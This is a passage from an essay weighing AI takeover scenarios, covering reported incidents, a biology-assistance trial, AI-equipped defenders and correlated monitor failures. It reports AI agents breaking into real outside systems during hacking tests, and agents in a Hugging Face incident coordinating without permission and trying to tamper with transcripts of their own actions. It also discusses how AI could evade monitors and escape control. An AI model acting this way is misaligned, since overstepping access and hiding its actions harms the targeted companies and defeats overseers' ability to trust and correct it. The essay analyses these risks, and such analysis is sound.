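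The claim that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle is unfalsifiable, at least until somebody specifies how much is enough. Specific takeover scenarios are falsifiable because their separate steps can fail. Agents might not cooperate unless told to, or they might be unable to hide from monitors, keep what they earn or run for months without their owners' knowledge. Researchers can test all of these steps on systems much weaker than a superintelligence. If increasingly capable agents keep failing at them, someone who expects a takeover should become less confident.

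It's also doubtful that the sceptics' comparisons are better founded. Luci, a commenter that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent and declares an interest in the outcome, replied to *But AI is Different*. It argues that if calling an unprecedented system different doesn't let anyone predict it confidently, neither does grouping it with past technologies. That leaves wide uncertainty, which is a reason for caution when the possible harm is so great.

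Luci is right that the objection applies to both sides. The history of electricity is a good guide to how slowly companies reorganise around a new technology, but electricity doesn't make decisions, so its history can't show whether people keep control of something that does. The relevant cases for that question are apes, conquered empires, corporations and armies, and they support different conclusions. Most armies obey their governments, though some have overthrown them. If every comparison is weak, that removes one reason for thinking a takeover impossible, but it doesn't make a takeover likely.

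### Break-ins and laboratory benches

By late 2026, some direct evidence existed about the first steps of these scenarios. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems.

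The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated without permission and, according to Chan and colleagues, also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. This supports part of what Karnofsky asked his readers to assume, since many agents cooperated against their operators' intentions and some tried to cover it up.

These incidents show that AI agents can reach outside systems, sometimes when nobody meant to give them the chance. But none of the break-ins tested whether agents could keep servers, money and electricity while people who know about the intrusion try to take them back, which is much harder than entering a network. The agents also seem to have been pursuing the tasks they were given. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. Such networks would be much stronger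 evidence that AIs could set up the headquarters Karnofsky describes.

The evidence on new technology points the other way, but it is older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends partly on skills people learn through hands-on practice, so an AI system that can explain the theory can't necessarily get the work done through an untrained helper.

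That is an obstacle to any plan that relies on tricking a few amateurs. The trial is much weaker evidence about an AI that hires experts or runs automated laboratories, and the models it tested were more than a year behind those of late 2026. The result also wasn't statistically significant, but a trial of 153 people could have missed a modest benefit.

### Defenders with AI of their own

All these routes look easier if we imagine an advanced AI facing people with today's tools. Grace, like Narayanan and Kapoor, would instead compare it with people who have the best AI tools available at the time. For example, an AI that made pictures independently would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had an AI image generator. She expects independent agents to keep an advantage where events move quickly, but to have less of one in large decisions,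 where people have time to consult a tool.

A less intelligent AI that people could control might defeat a more intelligent, hostile one that they couldn't, as titotal suggests. The chess results give this some support, because a weaker player with more resources can hold their own against a stronger one.

How much such allies help depends on the kind of attack. Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in computer security, because AI can speed up both. Defence is harder in biology. AI might help to design vaccines as quickly as viruses, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. A defender with an equally good AI could still lose months to manufacturing and vaccination.

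Karnofsky's more basic objection is that if AI systems cooperate against people, it makes no difference how many companies and governments own one, because the defenders' systems will be working against them too. In his view, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. Whether spreading AI among many owners offers protection therefore depends on whether the defenders' systems fail together. Suppose three monitors each miss one attack in five. All three miss the same attack less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008) if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 per cent of the time, as often as a single monitor, if they are copies with the same blind spot. Monitors from different developers, trained in different ways, should therefore be safer than a thousand copies of one model, though developers that train on each other's output may also pass on their blind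 spots.

Good monitoring isn't enough if people ignore its warnings. In *AI 2027*, the weaker AI catches the stronger one, but the committee votes to continue because a rival is close behind. In a later interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, proposes replacing that race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. This would give a committee time to check whether such a warning was true.
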